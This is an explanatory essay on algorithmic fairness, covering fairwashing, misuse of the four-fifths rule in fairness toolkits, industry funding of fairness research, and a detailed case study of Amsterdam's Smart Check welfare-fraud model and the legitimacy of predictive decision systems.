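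In general, if an explanation is wrong about a share d of all applicants, and a group makes up a share s of them, the errors can shift that group's apparent approval rate by up to d / s. In the example this is 0.02 / 0.1, or 20 percentage points. High fidelity therefore protects smaller groups less. An auditor can guard against this by calculating fairness metrics from the model's decisions rather than from the explanation, but outside critics seldom have the access to do so.

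The experiments prove that fairwashing is possible, but they don't show that any company has done it. A company that wanted to deceive people would have easier methods, as New York's audits show. Accidental misrepresentation may be the more common danger. An engineer who looks for a simple explanation with high fidelity can end up with one that misrepresents a small group, and would have no reason to notice.

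### How a rule of thumb became a pass mark

Fairness toolkits can also encourage overconfidence by attaching legal-sounding names and thresholds to their metrics. Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule to decide which employers to look at more closely. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, explain that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. The two approaches can give different results. If an employer selects 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio of 0.9 passes the rule, but chance would almost never produce that gap in groups so large. If another selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio of 0.6 fails the rule, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

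Watkins and colleagues trace how computer scientists turned this rule of thumb into a metric called "disparate impact", which is also the name of the body of law. The metric is no longer tied to employment, so people can apply it to loans or anything else. The original rule compares each group with whichever group has the highest rate, but the metric compares a minority with the majority, so it can leave out another minority that does better than both.

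They then examined seven fairness products, and six suggested a threshold of 80%. One, Aequitas, applied it to false positive rates as well as selection rates, and told users that a model within the range would "pass". The hiring vendor pymetrics published a toolkit that described four-fifths as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", the federal agency for equal employment. Two of the products were for finance, where different rules apply. The seventh, Fairlearn, suggested no threshold and avoided the legal name. But one data scientist who found no threshold in Fairlearn took the 80% from AI Fairness 360 instead.

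McKenna and Chen worked for Parity, an auditing company with a commercial interest in showing that free software can't replace experts. But their main point is easy to check against the guidelines, and the toolkits' documentation supports it. A manager who reads that a model has passed a "disparate impact" test could reasonably believe it is lawful. The tool's makers, rather than a vendor's publicists, make this misleading claim, probably unintentionally. Four of the toolkits had over 600,000 downloads in total, which indicates how far the claim could have spread but not how many people believed it.

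### Who pays for fairness work

Critics also argue that companies have too much influence over the fairness researchers who should scrutinise them. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. They examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies, as had more than half of those who had written about AI ethics.

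*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, by Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), examined a paper presented at the leading conference on algorithmic fairness, in which university researchers reported an audit of pymetrics' hiring software. Pymetrics had paid for the audit, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper. The audit checked whether the company had properly carried out its own promise to meet the four-fifths rule, but not whether the software found good employees. Young and colleagues drew on medicine, where conflicts of interest have long been a concern when companies fund evaluations of their own products.

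This evidence shows that companies had the means to influence research, but not that they changed any findings. Professors who take company money may have already agreed with the companies, which may prefer to fund people who do. A stronger study would compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded audits of similar products. Researchers have made such comparisons in medicine and found that industry-funded studies reach favourable conclusions more often. In the pymetrics case, the choice of question seems more important than any bias in the answer, since an audit can be honest about the four-fifths rule and still leave out validity.

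Commercial auditors face more direct pressure, because companies can choose whom to hire and whether to hire anyone. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often loses a job because the client's lawyers fear an audit will find a problem the company can't fix. Rumman Chowdhury, Parity's founder, said she had turned down audits when companies demanded to review them before publication. Contracts also nearly always keep the reports secret. So the public mostly sees audits of companies that expected to do well, and only when those companies agree to publish.

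### Do fairness labels change people's minds?

Experiments could directly test how a fairness claim affects acceptance by showing some people a system with the claim and others the same system without it. There are few such experiments, and their results are mixed. Scharowski and colleagues, in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), found that a label raised people's stated trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. But the label stood for trustworthiness in general, so the study can't isolate the effect of a fairness claim.

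In *Fairness and Explanation in AI-Informed Decision Making* (2022), Angerschmid and colleagues varied how fair a system was in online scenarios about health insurance and medical treatment. Low fairness reduced participants' trust in the system, but high fairness didn't increase it. If this holds elsewhere, bad fairness results lower trust more than good ones raise it. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), Wang, Harper and Zhu found that online workers rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this affected their ratings more than a description of the algorithm as very biased against some groups.

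These participants were members of the public imagining a decision. The people whose acceptance matters most are personnel managers, government buyers and legislators, who have budgets, lawyers and superiors to think about. Researchers could send managers descriptions of the same hiring tool with no mention of an audit, with a one-line statement that it had passed a bias audit, or with the full audit report and its caveats, and ask whether they would buy it and what evidence of validity they would want first. If managers who read the one-line statement asked for less evidence than those whose description didn't mention an audit, the charge would have much firmer support.

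### Ethics bashing and the use of a published audit

Accusations of ethics-washing can discredit useful work as well as misleading work. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti identified three mistakes that critics make: treating ethics as only a public relations strategy, setting it against political action, and dismissing moral philosophy as ivory-tower theorising. Bietti sees ethics as a form of inquiry that helps people compare policies, such as regulating a technology or leaving its makers alone. Critics need ethics too, because saying that a hiring test demeans applicants is a moral argument.

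Bietti was defending moral philosophy, which people can use to question whether a system should exist. Her defence applies only partly to fairness metrics, which can't be used that way. But it does show that a company's exploitation of fairness work is weak evidence that the work was worthless. ORCAA's report on HireVue, for example, contained real findings and honest caveats, regardless of how the press release used them.

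A charge about a company's motives is also hard to refute. If the company refuses an audit, it seems to have something to hide, and if it commissions one, critics can call the audit a stunt. ORCAA cited HireVue's voluntary audit as evidence that the company cares about fairness, while others saw it as evidence of cynicism. A more useful question is what the company has given up because of its fairness work. According to ORCAA, HireVue refuses to release any assessment that shows a large and statistically significant adverse impact. Counting the assessments it has held back, and the sales it has lost as a result, would show whether the rule constrains the company in practice.

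Published audits also give critics material they could not easily get otherwise. Gerchick and colleagues could not have shown that some of New York's audits were meaningless if the law had not made employers publish them. Audits can also shame companies into improving. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who worked on follow-up audits to *Gender Shades*, told The Markup that the original study named companies such as IBM and Microsoft to start a public conversation.

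This benefit depends on how much of the audit the public can see. Local Law 144 requires only a published summary, and most private contracts allow no publication. Reporters could show that HireVue had overstated its audit because the company had released the report, where ORCAA wrote on the first page that the audit was not comprehensive. Without the report, the public would have had only the press release.

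## What happened when Amsterdam tried to build a fair welfare-fraud model?

Smart Check was Amsterdam's model for screening welfare applications for errors and possible fraud. The city disclosed far more about it than New York requires employers to disclose about their hiring tools. It gave journalists the code, internal documents and several versions of the model, so outsiders can follow the city's fairness work from the first plans to the decision to stop.

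Journalists from Lighthouse Reports (an investigative newsroom), MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw told the story in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, published by Lighthouse, explains the newsroom's calculations. Privacy law kept the city from sharing applicants' records, so Lighthouse sent its tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse had to place some trust in the officials, and the city could not exactly reproduce all its earlier figures, but Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

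### How the city built the model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home. Payments can be delayed in the meantime. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, said that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

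The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over caseworkers' first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and treat vulnerable groups more fairly than caseworkers had. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

Officials knew how badly such projects could go. In the childcare benefits scandal that brought down the Dutch government, the state had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children. Amsterdam had also once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted gender, parenthood, neighbourhood and education as risk factors.

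Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that let staff trace each score back to individual characteristics. Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, so it depended on the judgement of the officials it was meant to improve on. If caseworkers had wrongly suspected one group more often, the model could learn to do the same. The city admitted that deciding which cases were "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective. Past investigations also differed from ordinary applications. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, while caseworkers flagged only around 7% of the benefit population.

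The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. It also assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights.

### The Participation Council's objection

The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives that advised the city on welfare, opposed Smart Check. City staff first presented the project to the council in late 2021. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It put the share of fraudulent applications at only around 3% and called the algorithm "disproportionate".

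According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, council members also thought it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud, and objected to processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. They worried that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

The city dropped age and some other variables, then continued with the project. Openresearch.amsterdam describes citizen participation as crucial to the project, and the council did get the model changed. But the council had asked the city to stop, and changing the variables did not address its objection that the whole project was disproportionate. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system.

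Elected politicians had little say at this stage either. The city council learned about Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The official decision, the City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024), says an evaluation had found that the participation system was not working properly. It promises a new system and does not mention Smart Check.

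### The first model's errors

Amsterdam published *The Fairness Handbook*, its guide to bias in AI, in May 2022. That same month, city analysts tested the first model on applications from the previous year. Experts rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

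Lighthouse's figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show how much a judgment of the model's fairness depends on the metric. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages Lighthouse published.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
| Not investigation-worthy, per 1,000 applicants | 530 | 403 |
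| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong among those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The false positive rate, which excludes applicants who warranted investigation, is 137 out of 530 (26%) for Dutch applicants and 177 out of 403 (44%) for non-Dutch applicants. The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by all three metrics: the false positive rate, the false positive share and the share flagged.

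The result reverses when wrongly flagged applicants are measured as a share of everyone flagged. The model was wrong about 137 of 346 flagged Dutch applicants and 177 of 530 flagged non-Dutch applicants, so a flagged Dutch applicant was more likely to have done nothing wrong than a flagged non-Dutch applicant. Someone defending the model could have cited this figure, much as Northpointe defended COMPAS by citing its equal precision across groups.

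The verdict reverses because the model also correctly flagged many more non-Dutch applicants. Officials had labeled 60% of non-Dutch applicants investigation-worthy, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants, and the model flagged a larger share of the investigation-worthy applicants in the non-Dutch group. Caseworkers usually flagged only about 7% of applicants, which suggests that suspicious cases were over-represented in this data too. If officials had been too quick to label non-Dutch applicants investigation-worthy, some of the flags counted as correct were mistakes.

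The city chose to equalise the false positive share because groundless investigations can be distressing, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It rejected the last metric in the table as too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency.

The city's metric, the share of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged, is a reasonable choice, but equalizing it would still have left honest non-Dutch applicants more likely to be flagged than honest Dutch ones. If the model had wrongly flagged 137 of every 1,000 applicants in both groups, the false positive rate would have been 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch applicants, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants counted as honest. So when officials judge more of a group to be suspicious, the metric allows the model to wrongly flag a larger fraction of that group's honest members.

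### Reweighting and its trade-offs

The team knew the city would cancel the project unless they reduced the bias, so they reweighted the training data, using a method like reweighing in AI Fairness 360. Among applicants who warranted investigation, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. They did the reverse for applicants who did not need investigating. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and suspicion. The model never saw anyone's nationality, but it could otherwise have learned that link through related characteristics.

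In tests, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. In internal testing, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at choosing applications for extra scrutiny. But the team did not try to close the gap between men and women, and Lighthouse found that the reweighting widened the gap in false positive rates between parents and other applicants. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

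Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to people who belonged to two groups at once. For example, suppose four groups are the same size, and the model wrongly flags 16% of Western men, 8% of Western women, 8% of non-Western men and 16% of non-Western women. The false positive share is then 12% for men, women, Western and non-Western applicants, but non-Western women are twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as Western women. An auditor can check for this, but the measurements get noisier as the groups get smaller.

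The reweighting equalised the false positive shares but widened the gap in how often flags were wrong. Lighthouse concludes from this that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another. That overstates the impossibility result, which rules out only full equality on all the metrics, so the gaps can still shrink together.

Suppose the city had found a model that made half as many errors of each kind in both groups. Using the figures in the table, all four gaps would have narrowed:

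| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | First model | Half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 15.6 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.0 points |
| Wrong among those flagged | 6.3 points | 1.1 points |

Amsterdam may not have been able to build a fair model from 3,400 cases with unreliable labels. Reweighting adds no new information about applicants, so it often just moves errors from one group to another, as seems to have happened with parents. But if a city believes every improvement must make something else worse, it has less reason to look for better data.

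### The pilot

Sources differ on when the pilot took place. Lighthouse gives June to August 2023, and Openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public list of government algorithms called the Algorithm Register, gives April to July. The dates may refer to different phases, since the pilot reportedly started with a limited set of applications.

It is also unclear what caseworkers did during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse's methodology says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could not compare the two for bias. According to the register, an investigator first checked whether each flagged application deserved investigation, and a different employee made the final decision on benefits.

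The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. It had hoped to investigate fewer people, but the model flagged more. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

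The model probably flagged too many applicants because more than half of its training cases were investigation-worthy, which would raise its scores. If exactly half had been, a score of 0.56 from a well-calibrated model would mean a 56% chance that an applicant needed investigating, among cases like these. If only 7% of ordinary applicants needed investigating, and the 15 characteristics were related to that need in the same way, the same score would mean a chance of only about 9%. Lighthouse says the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

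The reversed bias is harder to explain. In the pilot, the model was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, a pattern similar to the one the city had found among its caseworkers. A flag counted as wrong if an official judged the case not worth investigating, so a change in officials' judgements could have altered the measured bias even if the model stayed the same.

Chance may also have contributed, especially to the gap between men and women. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either group. If the false positive shares were higher, chance would be a less likely explanation.

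Openresearch.amsterdam describes the results more favourably, saying the city's final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account of performance is more convincing because it published its data and calculations, although the city supplied the totals. The two accounts of bias are closer than they seem. Lighthouse measured gaps in the pilot data, but De Koning also said that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating.

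Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. The council agreed to the decision the following April. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the project ended in autumn 2024, but this is probably a slip, because it also says the project ended nearly a year after Lighthouse began reporting in early 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte's contract.

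### Did the testing work?

Amsterdam's testing can be seen as a success, because the city tried the model on a limited scale, found that it didn't work and stopped. De Koning said the team had taken a scientific approach, to "see if it was going to work". Groot Wassink later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Smart Check therefore passes one practical test for ethics-washing, which is whether the ethical work could have stopped the project.

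Other authorities did much less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. Rotterdam suspended its model only after outsiders investigated it. Without any fairness work, Amsterdam might have used a biased model for years.

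But bias was only one reason Amsterdam ended Smart Check. The model also flagged too many people and did no better than caseworkers, so there was little reason to use it even without the bias. The same results could have led to a different decision, since De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but an elected politician chose to end it.

The city also had to run a live pilot to discover that its earlier fairness result would not hold. Unlike the first test, which had no consequences for applicants, the pilot could lead to them being investigated. The Participation Council had recommended stopping the project more than a year earlier, which would have spared applicants that risk and saved some of the money. The council could not have known how the pilot would turn out, but its argument about proportionality did not depend on the result.

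### Did fairness results keep a bad project going?

De Zwart thinks the city should never have tried to build the model. He acknowledged that the city had used every tool recommended for responsible AI, including a bias test and a human rights assessment, but called the project "fundamentally a bad idea". In early November 2023, he formally advised the city to end the project because the model risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk.

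The best evidence for this view comes from De Koning, who said of the results after reweighting, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." The team had expected the city to cancel the project if the bias remained, so the good result removed an obstacle to the pilot. The city also cited the result publicly, writing in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

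The Amsterdam case shows a fairness result helping a system go ahead more clearly than anything in the evidence on hiring software. The Participation Council had directly raised the question of whether to automate, and the city had heard its answer, so the case does not show that fairness work distracted the city from that question. The metrics gave officials a reason to continue despite the council's objection. IJmker was glad that staff had been thoughtful, but worried that their many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified.

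Whether the idea was wrong from the start depends on those questions. De Zwart doubts that a government should be allowed to use data about past behaviour to judge what citizens will do in future. This objection applies less directly to Smart Check than to bail decisions, because the model assessed applications people had already submitted. But the model still cast suspicion on people because they resembled others the city had investigated.

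Amnesty International argues in *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026) that the widespread use of risk profiling in policing, social security and migration is incompatible with human rights law, and calls for a ban. On that view, Amsterdam could not have fixed Smart Check with better data or a higher cut-off. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that has audited government algorithms, would allow profiling welfare recipients under strictly defined conditions and without using characteristics such as gender.

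The proportionality objection is easier to test. The Participation Council argued that scoring every applicant was out of proportion to a fraud rate of about 3%. The city was also looking for honest mistakes that could leave people in debt, so the model could have had benefits beyond catching fraud. But the pilot showed no clear improvement over caseworkers, which makes the extra data processing and investigations hard to justify.

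De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Members of the Participation Council and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the burden of reporting every change in circumstances, and officials' distrust of claimants. The city could not have used a fairness metric for Smart Check to compare the model with any of these other uses of the money.

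### Back to the caseworkers

After stopping Smart Check, the city went back to a process that, by the city's own analysis, was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the decision "a bit like no decision", because many of De Zwart's concerns also apply to caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process was discriminatory and added that the council had always said so.

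In the pilot, Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers did, found problems at about the same rate and showed a similar pattern of bias. Keeping it would therefore have put more people under investigation with no clear gain in fairness. Berkers is right that rejecting a biased model does not make the alternative fair, and Smart Check would have been much harder to reject if it had kept its early advantage over caseworkers.

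The city could also have removed bias in selection by checking everyone. Until 2007, its welfare department aimed to visit every applicant at home, which singled nobody out but intruded on far more people. Bodaar said one aim of Smart Check was to check only those who needed checking.

The project did give the city evidence of bias among its own caseworkers that it might not otherwise have collected. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, pointed out that nobody had tried to correct that bias systematically. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by mid-2025 it had postponed the report several times.

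In the City of Amsterdam's 2024 draft letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias entirely because every human has it. A second employee already checked each decision on an application. To find out whether bias played a role, Groot Wassink planned a pilot to add random checks to the checks prompted by suspicion.

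Random checks would put some people under scrutiny purely by chance, but they would also show how often officials find problems among people nobody suspected. The city could then see whether caseworkers' suspicions were equally accurate for different groups. It couldn't make this comparison when it trained Smart Check, because the training data covered only people officials had already chosen to investigate.

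## What should decide whether a model is deployed at all?

Amsterdam could test whether Smart Check treated groups equally, but those tests could not resolve the Participation Council's objection that the whole project was disproportionate. The same objection would apply to a hypothetical model with perfect fairness results.

A welfare office receives 10,000 applications, half from group A and half from group B. In each group, 3% of the applications are fraudulent, and the office's model catches 60% of the fraud with a false positive rate of 10%.

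| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applications | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Fraud cases the model finds | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Honest applicants | 4,850 | 4,850 | 9,700 |
| Honest applicants it wrongly flags | 485 | 485 | 970 |

All five figures from the first section's hiring example (selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate, precision and false positive share) are equal across the two groups. The base rates are equal too, so the impossibility result doesn't force a trade-off. The model also finds 180 cases of fraud among the 1,150 people it flags, whereas an office that picked 1,150 applicants at random would find about 35.

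But the model also wrongly flags 970 people, more than five for every case it finds. The office has spread this burden evenly, with equal numbers in each group, but that doesn't justify imposing it on anyone.

### Weighing the burden

Whether the burden is proportionate depends partly on what happens to people after the model flags them. Suppose each investigation costs the office $200 in staff time, and each fraud case it finds saves $2,000. The office saves $360,000 and spends $230,000, which leaves $130,000, or $134 for each wrongly flagged person. A letter asking for a missing payslip may well do less than $134 of harm, but stopping someone's benefits for two months almost certainly does more.

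Appeals can use up the rest of the savings. If half of the wrongly flagged people appeal, and each appeal costs $300 to hear, the office spends another $145,500 and loses money overall. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that this conflict between savings and appeals is common.

The office could also raise the model's cut-off score. Suppose the model then caught 30% of the fraud with a false positive rate of 1%. It would find 90 cases and wrongly flag 97 people, about one for each case. The fairness metrics would again be equal across the groups, so the office couldn't use them to choose between the two cut-offs.

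Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proposed allocating hip and knee replacements by predicting which older Americans would die within a year of surgery, since those patients would gain little from it. By their estimate, replacing the riskiest 10% of recipients with lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died within the year. The postponements would not be a pure loss, because other patients would benefit from those operations. Still, Wang and colleagues object that nobody can set an acceptable error rate without asking the people affected.

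Money is also a crude measure of such harms. Narayanan favours more cost–benefit analysis of these systems, but warns that freedoms are hard to value this way and that the analysis can obscure who bears the costs.

### Aims and authority

A proportionate burden still needs a legitimate purpose. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, argue that legitimacy, meaning whether it is morally justifiable to use machine learning or automation at all in a given situation, should come before other questions of fairness. They consider debating how a fundamentally unjust institution should distribute benefits and burdens at best a waste of time and at worst a way of propping it up. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, distinguish legitimacy, which concerns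 whether a system should have power over people, from fairness, which concerns how it should use that power.

A bad aim can be mistaken for a technical error. An American healthcare system used an algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The algorithm predicted how much patients would cost, and Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that it underestimated how much black patients would benefit. Black patients cost less than equally ill patients of other races because of disparities in who seeks and receives care. The usual conclusion is that the developers chose a poor stand-in for medical need and should have predicted something else. But Barocas and colleagues point out that the healthcare system may have wanted to cut costs. In that case, cost was the right thing to predict for that aim, and the aim itself was at fault.

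The welfare office might want to catch fraud, correct honest mistakes before they turn into debts, or discourage people from claiming benefits. It could use the same model for all three, with the same fairness results, but the last aim would be much harder to defend.

Someone also needs the authority to choose the aim. The cut-off determines whether 970 or 97 honest people come under suspicion, even though moving it looks like a technical adjustment. If the office buys the model and keeps the vendor's default setting, the vendor has made that decision. Wang and colleagues say government agencies often don't notice that they are delegating policy in this way. Narayanan gives the example of organ transplants, where algorithms have put maximising benefits such as years of life gained ahead of other moral considerations, apparently without much public debate.

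Using an accurate and fair model does not give the office that authority. According to the research group MINT, Stone and Mittelstadt believe that much existing work confuses legitimacy with public acceptance, or with values such as fairness, accuracy and efficiency. They draw instead on political philosophers' accounts of what entitles a state to rule, such as the consent of the governed or democratic authorisation. On the democratic account, the office would need a mandate to screen applicants in this way even if its model made no mistakes.

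Settling the aim first is difficult. Narayanan draws on a 1959 paper by Charles Lindblom, who argued that administrators can't rank their values in the abstract, but find out how much they value security or freedom by choosing between specific policies that offer different amounts of each. A model's developers, however, need a stated goal before they can train it, so the welfare office will probably have to revisit its aim after seeing the results. Officials who agreed to "reduce fraud" may reconsider when they learn that it means wrongly flagging 970 people.

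### Does the model predict what matters?

Unlike the invented office, a real one doesn't know exactly who committed fraud and has only its records. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) calls validity a prerequisite for fairness. Analysts usually calculate fairness metrics from the same kind of records used to train the model, so errors in those records can distort both the model and the metrics.

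The distortion can be large enough to hide a disparity. Coston and colleagues cite a study of police stops in New York City by Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou, which found that a model could have equal error rates among the people police had stopped but significantly unequal ones among all residents. Coston's earlier research on lending found that gaps between groups looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants. A welfare office that tests its model only on people it has already investigated has the same problem.

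The records may also measure the wrong thing. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but developers train risk scores on arrests. If police arrest black people more often than white people who behave the same way, a model can predict arrests accurately and still be wrong about crime. Nobody has a complete record of crimes to check the model's predictions against.

A model may be valid in one place but not in another. The Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial risk tool, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. According to Wang and colleagues, violent reoffending in some of the places that use the tool is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.

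Some products may hardly work anywhere. Narayanan, citing Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues (2022), says that many hiring tools don't necessarily work. In medicine, the company Epic claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool before a 2021 study measured its AUC at 0.63.

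Nobody has established how accurate a model must be to justify its use. Barocas and colleagues say that typical deployed models have an AUC between 0.7 and 0.8, which still means many errors. In child welfare, a small improvement over current practice could keep some children out of foster care, but they doubt this would console a family separated because of a false prediction. The required accuracy should therefore depend on what officials do with the score. A model too weak to justify removing a child may be good enough to help choose which families to offer help first.

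### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues argue for a presumption against what they call predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. A college practises it if it predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions. A college that admits everyone above a certain test score is only applying a rule, and one that trains a model on admissions officers' past decisions is copying their judgement. Smart Check was closer to copying judgement, since it learned from officials' opinions about which cases deserved investigation.

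Wang and colleagues identify seven recurring flaws. An accurate prediction may not tell officials which action would help. The model may predict a poor stand-in for what officials care about, or they may use it on people unlike those in its training data. Many events in people's lives are hard to predict by any method. Technical fixes can't remove every difference in error rates between groups. A proper appeals process uses up the savings, and people learn to game the score.

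To test how common these flaws are, the researchers searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and selected eight with serious consequences, including COMPAS, HireVue and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. They report some evidence of all seven flaws in every system, but describe it as partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations, including all seven for a life insurance model called Velogica. They attribute the weak evidence to secretive developers and a lack of research. That is plausible, but secrecy doesn't prove that a system has a particular flaw.

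They conclude that developers and the organisations using these systems should have to justify them, whereas until now campaigners have had to prove harm. This is a good rule for deciding who must provide evidence, because developers control the models and much of the data. It is less convincing as a prediction that nearly all such systems will fail. In Grimon and Mills's randomised trial, fewer children went to hospital with injuries when child-protection workers had a risk score. A developer with evidence like that has met much of the burden of proof.

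Wang and colleagues would demand more justification from governments than from private firms, and more for decisions people can't avoid by going elsewhere, for severe consequences, and for systems that impose burdens rather than offer opportunities. The welfare office's fraud model needs more justification on all four counts. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday and sends them advertisements is also practising predictive optimization, but it needs little justification.

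### What passing and failing are worth

The fraud model should be deployed only if its aim is legitimate, its predictions are valid, the burden it imposes is proportionate, people can contest its decisions, those deploying it have the authority to do so, and no better alternative exists. It must also treat groups equally. A bad fairness result can therefore be a reason not to deploy the model, but the other conditions still have to be met when the result is good.

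The textbook Narayanan co-wrote takes a similar view, treating fairness metrics as diagnostics. A disparity may be a sign of discrimination somewhere in the wider system, such as in the records or in officials' decisions. A model without a disparity can still have faults that the metrics were not designed to detect.

A bad test result doesn't always rule out deployment, though. Suppose the welfare office finds a second model that catches the same 180 cases of fraud but has a false positive rate of 2% in group A and 4% in group B, wrongly flagging 97 people in A and 194 in B. The second model fails a test for equal error rates, but it wrongly flags far fewer honest applicants in both groups than the first. If the office chose the first model because it passed the test, it would put 679 more honest people under suspicion, and neither group would benefit. The office should still investigate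 why the second model's error rates differ, in case faulty records are the cause.

If the current process is unfair, a good result can also be a reason to deploy the model, beyond removing an objection to it. Suppose the office's caseworkers find 150 cases of fraud and wrongly investigate 1,200 people, 400 from A and 800 from B. The first model would find 30 more cases, wrongly flag 230 fewer people and close the gap between the groups. Honest applicants in A would be slightly worse off, but the model's equal error rates would be a real argument for replacing the caseworkers.

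### Are human decisions worse?

That is the main defence of using models, and the best-known evidence for it comes from bail decisions. In a 2018 paper, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues simulated letting an algorithm decide which defendants to jail before trial. Narayanan reports that in their simulations, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or the jailing rate fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Racial disparities could also shrink in either case. The researchers argued that an algorithm would improve on judges however society chose to balance crime against detention.

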